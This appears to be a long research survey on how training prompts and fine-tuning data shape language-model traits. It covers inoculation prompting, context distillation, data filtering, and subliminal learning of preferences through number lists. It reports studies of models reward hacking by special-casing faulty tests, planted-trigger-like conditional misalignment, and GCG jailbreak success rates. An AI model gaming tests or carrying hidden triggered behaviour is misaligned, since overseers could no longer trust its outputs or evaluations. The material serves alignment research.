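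They also tried to reduce this distance directly by first training a model to respond to web text under the playful-mentor prompt as it would with no system prompt. Reward hacking learned under the mentor prompt then spread completely to other prompts, eliminating an earlier gap of 18.5 percentage points between the training prompt and the others. The gap for goblins shrank only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, so distance from the default state leaves much of the goblin gap unexplained.

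### Training on the model's own responses

Most of these experiments used off-policy responses, which come from another model or a person. Dubiński and colleagues suspected that on-policy responses, which come from the model being trained, would leave weaker triggers, because when an inoculation prompt already produces a behaviour, training has little to add.

The researchers told models to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods, such as that Mars is the eleventh planet from the Sun, then trained them on those answers with the same instruction in place. Because training a model on unfiltered samples of its own answers would hardly change it, they applied an arbitrary filter, which in the first version discarded any answer containing a word that began with "a". The table gives the rates of broad misalignment under the exact inoculation prompt.

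| Model and filter | On-policy responses | Off-policy responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no words beginning with "a" | 11.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, no words beginning with "a" | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, at least 12 words and no "was" | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, at most 8 words and none beginning with "s" | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, at most 8 words and none beginning with "s" | 15.1% | 16.1% |

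GPT-4.1 also stopped reacting to harmless and opposite versions of the prompt when it trained on its own answers. The filters may partly explain why the results for Qwen3-32B look contradictory. Only 22% of Qwen's answers passed the first filter, compared with 45% for the second, and a heavily filtered sample of a model's own answers is no longer very typical of that model.

A finer comparison supports this. The researchers collected false answers to the same questions from five models and ranked them by how probable each was under the model to be trained. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the inoculation prompt rose from 0.2% with the most probable answers to 8.7% with the fourth most probable, then dipped slightly. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 2.7% to 15.8%. The model that wrote most of the answers also varied by rank, so probability may not be the only cause.

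In the educational setting, on-policy responses worked even better. GPT-4.1's rate under the classroom wrapper fell from 8.0% to zero when it had written the insecure code itself, and a second way of generating the code gave nearly the same result. The rate for bad security advice requested for teaching also fell from 11.6% to zero. Qwen3-32B's rate on the security advice had little room to fall, since it was only 3.3% with off-policy responses.

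The benefit depended on keeping the teaching framing in the request. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own insecure code without that framing, it gave misaligned answers to 28.7% of plain questions. When it trained on security advice without the framing, its own responses led to more misaligned answers than another model's did (76.8% against 56.3%). A low rate with the framing might also mean that the model had learned very little.

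### Reasoning traces and clean examples

Reasoning might weaken a trigger by spelling out an innocent explanation, for example that the user wants a wrong answer as part of a game. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training DeepSeek-V3.1 on Qwen's false answers, with and without the reasoning behind them. Under the exact inoculation prompt, the rate was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% without it.

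Reasoning itself lowered the rate only from 6.3% to 3.1%. Both figures are far below the 18.4% from the earlier off-policy run, but that comparison is unfair because the earlier run used answers of at most 8 words and this one used answers of at least 20. In Qwen3-32B, reasoning did not help, and the rate was 17.0%, about the same as before.

Ordinary inoculation never shows the model how to behave when nobody asks for the unwanted trait, a problem that Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) address in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They took a clean 5% of the examples, which had the wanted trait without the unwanted one, and paired them with varied prompts that didn't request the unwanted trait. They repeated these examples until the copies made up a quarter of the training data, and inoculated the rest as usual.

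The method reduced leakage, where an unwanted trait appears under prompts that do not ask for it, in all six setups. On average, it also preserved more of the wanted trait than ordinary inoculation did. Part of the gain came from repeating the clean examples. But the method still did better than a version that repeated the same examples equally often and put the inoculation prompt before all of them. Both versions used identical responses, so the remaining gain came from the prompts.

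The method relies on keeping faulty responses out of the clean examples. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues let some in, leakage rose substantially, but mistakenly inoculating some clean examples did little harm. Users could also still elicit the unwanted trait by asking for it.

### What a test can miss

A test can mistake a conditional trait for an absent one if its prompts differ from the training prompts. Let $q$ be the share of prompts that contain a trigger. The overall rate of the trait is then

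$$q\,p_{\text{trigger}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{no trigger}}$$

A test without any trigger prompts measures only $p_{\text{no trigger}}$, no matter how many prompts it includes. A test that draws prompts at random from real use may still miss the misbehavior if the trigger is rare. Suppose one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, and the model misbehaves on 22.3% of those prompts, as GPT-4o did under the coding prompt. A test of 800 random prompts would have about an 84% chance of finding no misbehavior, while a service handling a million prompts a day would produce over 200 bad answers daily.

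Dubiński and colleagues point to a case from a more realistic training pipeline. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied safety training to a misaligned model, using chat-like prompts. The misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

Training prompts can become triggers even when the training data contains no bad behaviour. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on sound advice about keeping and sharing data, such as retaining research data so that others can reproduce a result. They then asked the models about situations where the same advice would violate someone's privacy, such as handling an app's user data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% before training to 11.9–31.2% after it. On the eight questions usually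 used to test for emergent misalignment, the same models stayed below 1%.

Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably fix this, but adding 50 good answers about privacy did. The cause again seems to be how the model represents prompts. The original models represented questions about research data and questions about app users very similarly, and fine-tuning shifted both representations in similar ways. When Bakman and colleagues made these representations less similar during training, misalignment fell in most settings, though the models also fit the training responses somewhat less well.

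The remedy and the test both require knowing which contexts may act as triggers. Someone with access to the training data can build test prompts from its recurring features, such as a code template or a classroom framing. Running the same prompts on the original model rules out those that produce the trait without fine-tuning. Someone without access to the data would have to guess, and few people would think to try a prompt like "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

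## Removing the prompt that produced the response

Inoculation leaves the added prompt in the training data, while context distillation takes it out before training.

Let $c$ be the extra context, such as a system prompt, and $x$ the user's message. The teacher is the original model $p_0$ with $c$ in its prompt, and its response $y$ is a sample from $p_0(y \mid c, x)$. The student $p_\theta$ usually starts as a copy of the same model, and learns to produce $y$ from $x$ alone. The objective is to minimize

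$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid c, x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \frac{p_0(y \mid c, x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}$ over the teacher's responses, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The ordinary SFT loss on sampled responses differs from the KL divergence, on average, only by a constant, so the same parameters minimize both.

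Suppose $c$ is the system prompt "Give all temperatures in Celsius", and a user asks how hot an oven should be for bread. The model answers in Celsius 95% of the time with $c$ and 20% of the time without it. If we consider only whether the response uses Celsius, the divergence before training is $0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.20} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.80} \approx 1.34$. It reaches zero when the student answers in Celsius 95% of the time with no system prompt.

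If the developer left $c$ in the training prompt, teacher and student would start out identical, and training would on average change nothing. In the simplified case where a response is one token and training moves only the final scores, the average push on a response's score is

$$p_0(y \mid c_{\text{generate}}, x) - p_0(y \mid c_{\text{train}}, x)$$

which here is $0.95 - 0.20 = 0.75$ towards Celsius. The mismatch between the two prompts is the whole cause of the learning. It takes neither a stronger teacher nor a correct answer.

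The student is trained without the instruction, so it can learn the rule only from the responses, and it may learn a different one. If every training question is about baking, the data don't establish whether the student should use Celsius for the weather. If $c$ also bans mentioning a rival's ovens and no user brings them up, a reader would find no sign of that ban in the data.

### How much of the prompt a student keeps

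Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted a model to behave as if it had read a prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, without the prompt taking up context every time. Fine-tuning on the prompt's own text would have taught the model to expect text like the prompt rather than to behave as if it had read it. Distillation worked better, although its advantage shrank a lot when they gave the model a short prompt after training.

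In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) measured how much of an instruction's effect passes from a teacher model to a student that never receives the instruction. Their 11-billion-parameter teacher received a task description with four worked examples, two of them deliberately bad, while the student received only the input. Training raised the student's average score for overlap with reference answers across ten tasks from 9.0 to 34.7. The teacher scored 43.4, so the student closed about three-quarters of the gap.

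The part of the prompt that remains also matters. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues replaced the instructions for four classification tasks with index numbers, then shuffled the numbers and distilled again. When each number appeared only with its own task's inputs, accuracy was 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one, because the student mostly relied on the inputs and ignored the number. When the inputs were mixed across tasks, accuracy was 70% with the right number and 16% with a wrong one.

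Later work used documents instead of instructions. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, call their version prompt distillation. A teacher with the 2024 Olympic medal counts in its prompt answers that France won 16 gold medals, and the student learns to give that answer from the question alone. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the sampled token alone. The table shows the percentage of questions about four document collections that Llama-3-8B answered correctly.

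| Method | Amazon reviews | Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.1 | 61.2 | 38.2 | 20.8 |
| Training to predict the documents | 39.5 | 63.1 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| SFT on generated answers | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 69.8 |
| Prompt distillation | 86.1 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 79.5 |
| No training, retrieved documents in the prompt | 86.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 78.6 |

The SFT baseline is also a form of context distillation, because the model wrote the training answers with the document in view. The gain of five to ten points over SFT therefore comes mainly from matching probabilities, but SFT achieved most of the improvement over the untrained model without doing so. Distillation replaced the documents less well on questions that combine facts from several of them, scoring 70.0% against 79.5% for the untrained model with retrieved documents. It also reduced general ability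 somewhat, lowering the score on a harder version of MMLU from 38.3 to 34.0, though SFT lowered it further, to 31.9.

For the 8-billion-parameter student, replacing the teacher with the stronger 70-billion-parameter Llama lowered accuracy on three of the four collections. Kujanpää and colleagues suspect this happens because the student's training goes into imitating the larger model's style.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) applies the idea to safety rules. OpenAI put the relevant part of its safety specification in the system prompt, had a reasoning model respond, filtered the results with a reward model that was given the rules, and deleted the system prompts before SFT. The responses kept their written reasoning, which often referred to the rules, so the model trained on them could learn the content of the rules as well as their effects. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* used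 injected system prompts in a similar way.

OpenAI reports that o1, which it trained with this method, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time while refusing fewer harmless requests. Those comparisons are between whole models, and o1 also went through reinforcement learning against the same specification, so they don't show how much the deleted prompts contributed.

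### When the student writes the responses

In the versions above, the student practises on text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write $y$ without $c$, and then have the teacher, which does see $c$, assess each token. The loss reverses the order of the two distributions:

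$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

This penalizes the student for choosing tokens to which the prompted teacher assigns low probability. The instruction now influences the student through the teacher's probabilities, and the teacher doesn't generate any responses.

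They distilled a system prompt for medical multiple-choice questions, with these accuracies:

| Model | No prompt | Prompt kept | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |

On-policy training also hurt performance on other tasks less. After a safety prompt was distilled into a smaller Qwen model, medical accuracy was about four points higher with on-policy training than with the off-policy method. But on-policy training wasn't always better on the target task. With the safety prompt, the two methods tied at about 83% for Llama-3.2-3B.

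Oddly, the students beat the same model when it is given the prompt. Ye and colleagues attribute a similar result on maths and games to the extra questions the student sees in training. In those experiments they also kept whichever checkpoint scored best on the test, which inflates every trained student's score.

Neither loss constrains how the student behaves if the prompt is restored. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, tested this on 14 combinations of model and task after on-policy distillation. In eight of them, restoring the original context lowered accuracy, often because the student got questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the context. A student can therefore reproduce the effect of an instruction and still behave differently when the instruction is restored. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the student's outputs with and without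 the context reduced these reversals in 12 of the 14 combinations, by 7.2 percentage points on average.

### A reward hacker trained on honest code

These developers all wanted the student to act as if the missing prompt were still there. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) asked what happens when the prompt encourages bad behavior but a filter removes every response that shows it.

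The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by special-casing that test. In the system prompt, they told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. Under this prompt, 28% of responses were hacks. The researchers sampled ten responses per problem, kept only honest solutions, and checked the resulting 146 examples by hand, finding two or three hacks that the automated judge had missed.

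They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these honest solutions with and without the system prompt. Keeping the prompt reduced hacking, but removing it significantly increased hacking on new problems of exactly the same kind. The increase was nearly as large as the one from training only on hacks with the prompt kept.

That last comparison is less striking than it sounds, because keeping a prompt that asks for hacks works much like an inoculation prompt, and training on hacks with such a prompt should teach less hacking than usual. The two runs on honest code are more informative, since they moved in opposite directions even though they used the same responses and differed only in the prompt.

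The explanation is in the written reasoning. In half of the honest responses the model mentions the test cases, in 32% it says it intends to pass them, and in 20% it points out that a test is wrong. In one response, the task is to return the smallest of three numbers, and the faulty test expects 20 from the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considers adding a condition to work around the error, decides to "implement the correct logic first", and writes an honest function. When the system prompt is removed, training on these responses teaches the model to think about the tests without being asked.

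Training on responses that contain no hacks can still raise the hack rate if it makes the model reason about passing the tests more often. Let $r$ be the share of responses that reason about passing the tests and $h$ the share of those that go on to hack, so the hack rate is $r \times h$. Suppose $r$ is 10% and $h$ is 50%, for a hack rate of 5%. If training raises $r$ to 40% and lowers $h$ to 20%, the hack rate rises to 8%. A commenter on the post suggests a similar explanation, that the model already assigned high probability to honest answers but not to this kind of reasoning, so training changed the reasoning more.

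The results on other models fit this. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest responses without the system prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked often. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. I find the explanation convincing but incomplete, because nobody has reported training on the code alone with the reasoning deleted. If hacking still rose, something in the honest programs themselves would have to be causing it.

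### Pairing a response with a more permissive prompt

Azarbal and colleagues called their procedure "re-contextualization", but the name now refers to a method that works in the opposite direction. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes recontextualization as generating responses under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then training on them under prompts that permit it.

| Procedure | Prompt for generating | Prompt for training | Intended or observed change |
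|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | Requests a behaviour | No request | More of the behaviour |
| Perfect-labels experiment | Encourages hacking | No encouragement | More hacking, despite the filter |
| Recontextualization | Discourages misbehaviour | Permits misbehaviour | Less misbehaviour |

The formula for the average push suggests why this might work. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time under a discouraging prompt, 20% under a neutral one and 60% under a permissive one. Training on responses generated under the discouraging prompt pushes misbehaviour down by $0.20 - 0.05 = 0.15$ if they are paired with the neutral prompt, and by $0.60 - 0.05 = 0.55$ if they are paired with the permissive one. If a few of the responses are still bad, the permissive prompt also makes them less surprising to the model, as an inoculation prompt does.

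The larger effect occurs under the permissive prompt, so its value depends on how much carries over to ordinary prompts. It probably also has a drawback, because the model is learning to behave better than its instructions require. In experiments on response length, Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh found that training a model against an instruction teaches it to partly ignore that instruction.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

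An attentive reader could find the hacking in the reasoning in the perfect-labels experiment, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the responses contain no visible sign of what the student learns. In Tan and colleagues' owl experiment, for example, a student picked up the teacher's favourite animal from number lists alone, without seeing the system prompt used to generate them. Cloud and colleagues discarded anything that wasn't a properly formatted list before training. A control student, trained on lists from a teacher without such a prompt, did not pick up the preference.

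The effect is real but varies with the preference and the model. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained each student on 10,000 lists of numbers. Qwen2.5-7B students trained on lists from a teacher with a preference for Trump named him as their favourite politician in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for the control. But students trained on lists from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The effect was weaker in Gemma than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral. Sequences of chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less strongly than numbers.

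They also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. That rules out an obvious surplus of certain numbers, although a more powerful classifier might find a pattern.

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers required the teacher and student to share a starting model. A short calculation shows why that should help. Suppose fine-tuning gave the teacher its trait by moving the shared parameters by a small amount $\delta$. If the student has moved by $\Delta$, its divergence from the teacher is approximately $\tfrac12(\delta-\Delta)^\top F(\delta-\Delta)$, where $F$ measures how strongly the outputs on the training prompts respond to changes in the parameters. The student's first gradient step is $\Delta = \eta F\delta$, so

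$$\delta^\top \Delta = \eta\,\delta^\top F\,\delta \;\ge\; 0$$

The step cannot move the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer, whatever the training prompts are about. This isn't guaranteed for a model with a different starting point, because the same parameter has a different function in that model. The result doesn't show whether the movement is large enough to change the student's favourite animal.

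The requirement has exceptions. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), traits can cross between models when the training prompts cover many subjects. Much of this transfer may not be subliminal. In the main example, phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions and a filter removes every answer that refers to the teacher's preference. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) note that people and language models can often still identify the preference from the remaining answers. They found only weak transfer between different models through number lists. The traits that Google DeepMind traced to Gemini's responses can't be purely subliminal either, since teachers from other model families also passed them on.

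### What the student learns from the numbers

Researchers located the signal at rare positions where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different next tokens. One early theory instead attributed the effect to entanglement between the word "owl" and certain number tokens, so that making one more likely makes the others more likely. But the effect survived when the researchers trained only on tokens without that link.

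Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how those choices could add up to a preference. They averaged the change that the system prompt makes to the model's internal activations $h$, compared with a neutral prompt $n$:

$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(c, x) - h(n, x)\big]$$

Adding this one vector to a model with no special prompt made it generate number lists that passed the trait on. Removing the vector from a prompted teacher's activations stopped nearly all transfer. Training shifted the student's activations in a direction closely aligned with the vector, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that students moved 26% of the way along their teacher's direction on average.

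This account also predicts which traits will fail to transfer. Steering Qwen towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs never made it prefer them, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers. Across 16 animals, the correlation between steering success and transfer was 0.75. The account also helps explain why the teacher and student need to share a starting model, because a vector that represents "owl" in one model may not represent anything in another. When Blank and colleagues steered an OLMo model with its own trait vectors, it became worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen teacher with the same trait had written. Similar traits seem to have related directions, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's favourite colour tends to spill over to similar colours.

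The training prompt still determines where the preference appears. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model. They used Qwen's default system prompt, which only identifies it as Qwen, a helpful assistant from Alibaba Cloud. In their strongest such run, the trained model named the wolf 50.4% of the time under that prompt and 12.9% under an empty one. A model trained under a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT named the wolf 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's. Switching off the trained adapter only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for the animals they checked. The student learned the preference from the responses but tied it to the nearest fixed part of its prompt, much as it would tie a behavior to a planted trigger.

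Nief and colleagues also concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, because it was strongest at medium adapter sizes and disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. Feng and colleagues correct part of this. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each size, the smallest adapters transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters trained. These percentages are best cases because they come from the learning rate that produced the strongest trait.

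Adapter size doesn't seem to be the real cause, because large adapters also picked up the preference when training penalized large changes or used more unique lists. Full training also transferred the trait with orders of magnitude more data. Feng and colleagues suggest that all of these conditions push the student towards a simpler solution, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to explain the teacher's numbers. Researchers still disagree about the optimizer. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent fails to install the vector, but *Subliminal Steering* (2026) and Feng and colleagues both found that it can.

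A related method, logit-linear selection, does without a biased teacher's writing altogether. It starts from an existing dataset in which each prompt $p$ has a preferred response $r^+$ and a rejected one $r^-$, and scores each pair by how much a system prompt $s$ would shift a model towards the preferred response:

$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p, s)}{\pi(r^- \mid p, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p)}{\pi(r^- \mid p)}$$

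The developer keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains the student on them without $s$, using preference optimization instead of SFT. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the student learned the preference described in $s$ with some datasets and settings, including an existing dataset whose responses had been written without $s$.

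## Choosing, filtering and pairing fine-tuning data

If a developer can give a student a preference by choosing which existing examples to keep, dropping the right examples might remove an unwanted trait. Rosser and Lee tested this on a scaled-down version of Olmo 3's SFT. They started from the 7-billion-parameter model after mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that concentrates on maths, code, instructions and reasoning. They trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data.

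### Removing the examples that show a trait

They chose seven behaviours that differed between the fine-tuned model and the mid-trained one: using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user.

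For each behaviour, Rosser and Lee ranked the training examples by how much they seemed to contribute to it. One ranking came from a language model that read and scored every example. Others came from a simple classifier on the model's activations (a probe), from the way fine-tuning shifted those activations, and from EK-FAC, which estimates an example's influence from gradients. They then removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model, and compared it with one trained after removing the same number at random.

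Targeted removal of 10% of the data was generally no better than random removal for every behaviour except refusal, and removing 25% still left most of each behaviour in place. The probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but the model from that training run had barely become an assistant and scored low on the other behaviours too. The result for feelings is especially odd because only about 0.2% of the examples contain "valid" along with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less.

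The language-model judge may have been a poor test of that case. It was instructed to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect influences such as deference and hedging, so it may not have ranked the obvious examples highest. But the other methods had no such instructions and also failed.

A model trained only on coding problems still leaned liberal and presented both sides. It used bold type and validated feelings less than the model trained on the full sample, and it refused no more often than before SFT. When Rosser and Lee added to the coding data the examples ranked highest for refusal, refusals came back. Refusal therefore depends on identifiable examples, while much of the model's other behavior appears after almost any training as an assistant.

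They also edited the responses to remove the double asterisks that mark bold type, but the share of answers with bold type did not fall. This is hard to explain, because by the first-order rule, training on plain text wherever the model predicted asterisks should have made bold less likely.

Rosser and Lee's best guess is that mid-training had already taught the model most of these behaviours as part of an assistant's character, and that SFT mainly got the model to adopt that character. For some behaviours, the mid-trained model matched the fine-tuned one when they started its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers. Filtering also worked somewhat better when they started from a version of Olmo that had not been mid-trained, particularly for validating feelings.

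Only 14.5% of the mid-trained model's responses were usable as assistant answers, compared with 49% after the small SFT run and 98% for the released model. Some of the apparent change in traits therefore came from the model staying on task more often. The full SFT run might also teach traits that the small one only brought out.

### A case where filtering works

A positive control showed that the ranking methods can work. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary chats. They then used each method to remove half of the mixture and retrained the model on the rest.

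| Ranking method | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The judge missed 163 risky examples, but these were too few among the chats to produce any misaligned answers on the test. EK-FAC found more risky examples than the activation method but reduced misalignment less, so the reduction doesn't depend only on how many risky examples are removed.

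This is a much easier problem than filtering Olmo's data because all the harmful examples come from one source, a reader can recognize them, and the remaining chats do not teach the trait. Few real traits meet all three conditions. Date confusion, for instance, persisted when Engels and Nanda dropped the date prompts but disappeared when they replaced the responses. The bold-type test suggests that even changing the responses may not remove a trait the model had before SFT.

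### Filters aimed at safety

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can make a model easier to prompt into harmful behaviour, even when none of the examples looks harmful. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for the examples responsible in Tülu 3, a dataset of 939,343. They scored each example by how closely its gradient matched those of unsafe responses to other prompts. By the first-order rule, a training step on a high-scoring example should make unsafe responses more likely. To reduce the computation needed, they compressed the gradients, used only the model's last four blocks of layers, and grouped 43,469 unsafe responses into clusters. They then removed the highest-scoring 20% of Tülu 3 and trained three small models on the rest.

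The table shows the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts the tokens until the model is likely to comply.

| Model | All of Tülu 3 | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Gradient filtering also gave the lowest success rates for a multi-turn attack, and most capability scores stayed close to those from training on the full data. All the gradients came from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the gradient scores were useful even for models from other families.

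The judge did well on risky financial advice and badly here, probably because most of these examples don't look unsafe. Examples with high gradient scores included a disproportionate number of Python error messages, simple requests to write a function, and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct tasks may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they call these patterns suggestive and did not test them separately.

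The gradient signal can also be weak. On Betley and colleagues' code datasets, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a misaligned Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time in a misaligned Qwen model (chance is 50%).

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead found the direction in the model's activations that separates complying with harmful requests from refusing them, then measured how far each training response would move the model along it. They removed the riskiest 20% of 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly and fine-tuned on the rest. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers on one of their three tests.

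| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| All 10,000 examples | 61.75% | 80.5% |
| Riskiest 20% removed, by an earlier gradient method | 52.0% | 71.5% |
| Riskiest 20% removed, by DataShield | 32.5% | 47.0% |

DataShield roughly halved the rate, but the model still gave harmful answers three to four times as often as before fine-tuning. The comparison also lacks a version with a random 20% of the data removed, which was an important baseline for Olmo. I would put less weight on the Dolly results for the other two models, because one rival method has identical scores for both models on all three tests, which looks like a copying error.

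After ordinary fine-tuning, the models still seemed to recognize harmful requests, since their activations separated these from harmless ones. The training mainly made them more compliant. This helps explain why removing a fifth of the data is not enough, as most of the remaining examples also show a user asking for something and getting it. A much stricter selection worked far better. Llama 3 gave harmful answers 2% of the time after training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring Dolly examples, compared with 37% for 1,000 random examples and 91% for the 1,000 highest-scoring ones.

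These results conflict with the Olmo study less than they seem to. Both safety filters target compliance with harmful requests, which is closely related to refusal, the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter. The filters also had an easier goal, since the gradient filter reduced successful attacks by about 15% to 22% in relative terms, which is useful but far from removing the behaviour.

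### Varying the prompts

A curator can also vary how prompts present the same task. According to Choi, work on Natural Instructions, FLAN and T0 found that training on diverse task instructions helps models with unseen tasks. But different tasks also need different responses, so that work does not isolate the effect of prompt wording.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that fixed prompts explain much of SFT's reputation for memorizing instead of generalizing. In one task, they trained models to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, using the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". They then changed the commands in the test prompt, for example to 1 for up and 2 for down.

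In the varied version of the training data, four random words replaced the usual commands in each example, and the prompt explained what each word meant. The table gives the success rates for the Qwen model, with and without written reasoning in the training responses.

| Training data | Usual commands | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
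| Varied prompts, answers only | 91% | 92% | 89% | 84% | 9% |
| Fixed prompt, with reasoning | 100% | 73% | 80% | 22% | 28% |
| Varied prompts, with reasoning | 100% | 97% | 98% | 100% | 40% |

The model trained on fixed prompts could still play the game, despite the zeros. When Lin and colleagues told it to answer in numbers while the game still accepted only the old words, it solved 93% of the puzzles because it ignored the new instruction and kept writing "up" and "down". The instructions had never changed during training, so the model could reduce the loss without using them.

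Varied prompts fixed the failure to follow instructions but did not make the model better at harder puzzles. The result was the same in a card game where players combine four cards to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king always counted as 10. When these cards counted as 5 in the test, varied prompts raised Qwen's success rate from 23% to 71%. When they counted as 12, a larger number than any in training, the success rate was only 9% with varied prompts. Adding written reasoning to the responses raised it to 90%.

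In the Sokoban data, changing the prompt also changed the correct response. If the prompt said that "apple" meant up, the model had to write "apple" to move up, so it could only reduce the loss by reading the instruction. A paraphrase leaves the correct response the same and gives the model no such reason to read the instruction, so this result doesn't support simply paraphrasing every prompt.

This also reconciles the result with Choi's finding that training on one fixed instruction made several models less sensitive to paraphrases. A model that has learned to ignore the instruction will do well on tests that only reword it but badly on tests that change the task.

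The evidence comes from two games and two models, and Lin and colleagues chose the best checkpoints using the test scores. They report that SFT with varied prompts and reasoning examples usually matched or beat reinforcement learning. But the reasoning examples came from a model they had first trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so the SFT results also depended on reinforcement learning.

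### Choosing questions, teachers and answers for capability

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of ablations, with more than 1,000 experiments to find good training data for reasoning. In most, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 31,600 examples and averaged its scores on eight maths, coding and science benchmarks.

| Choice | Options | Average score |
|---|---|---|
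| Source of coding questions | Best / worst of 27 sources | 38.8 / 21.6 |
| Number of coding sources mixed | 1 / 2 / 4 / 8 / 16 | 39.9 / 41.3 / 38.6 / 37.0 / 36.4 |
| Filter for maths answers | Random / checked by GPT | 41.6 / 40.0 |
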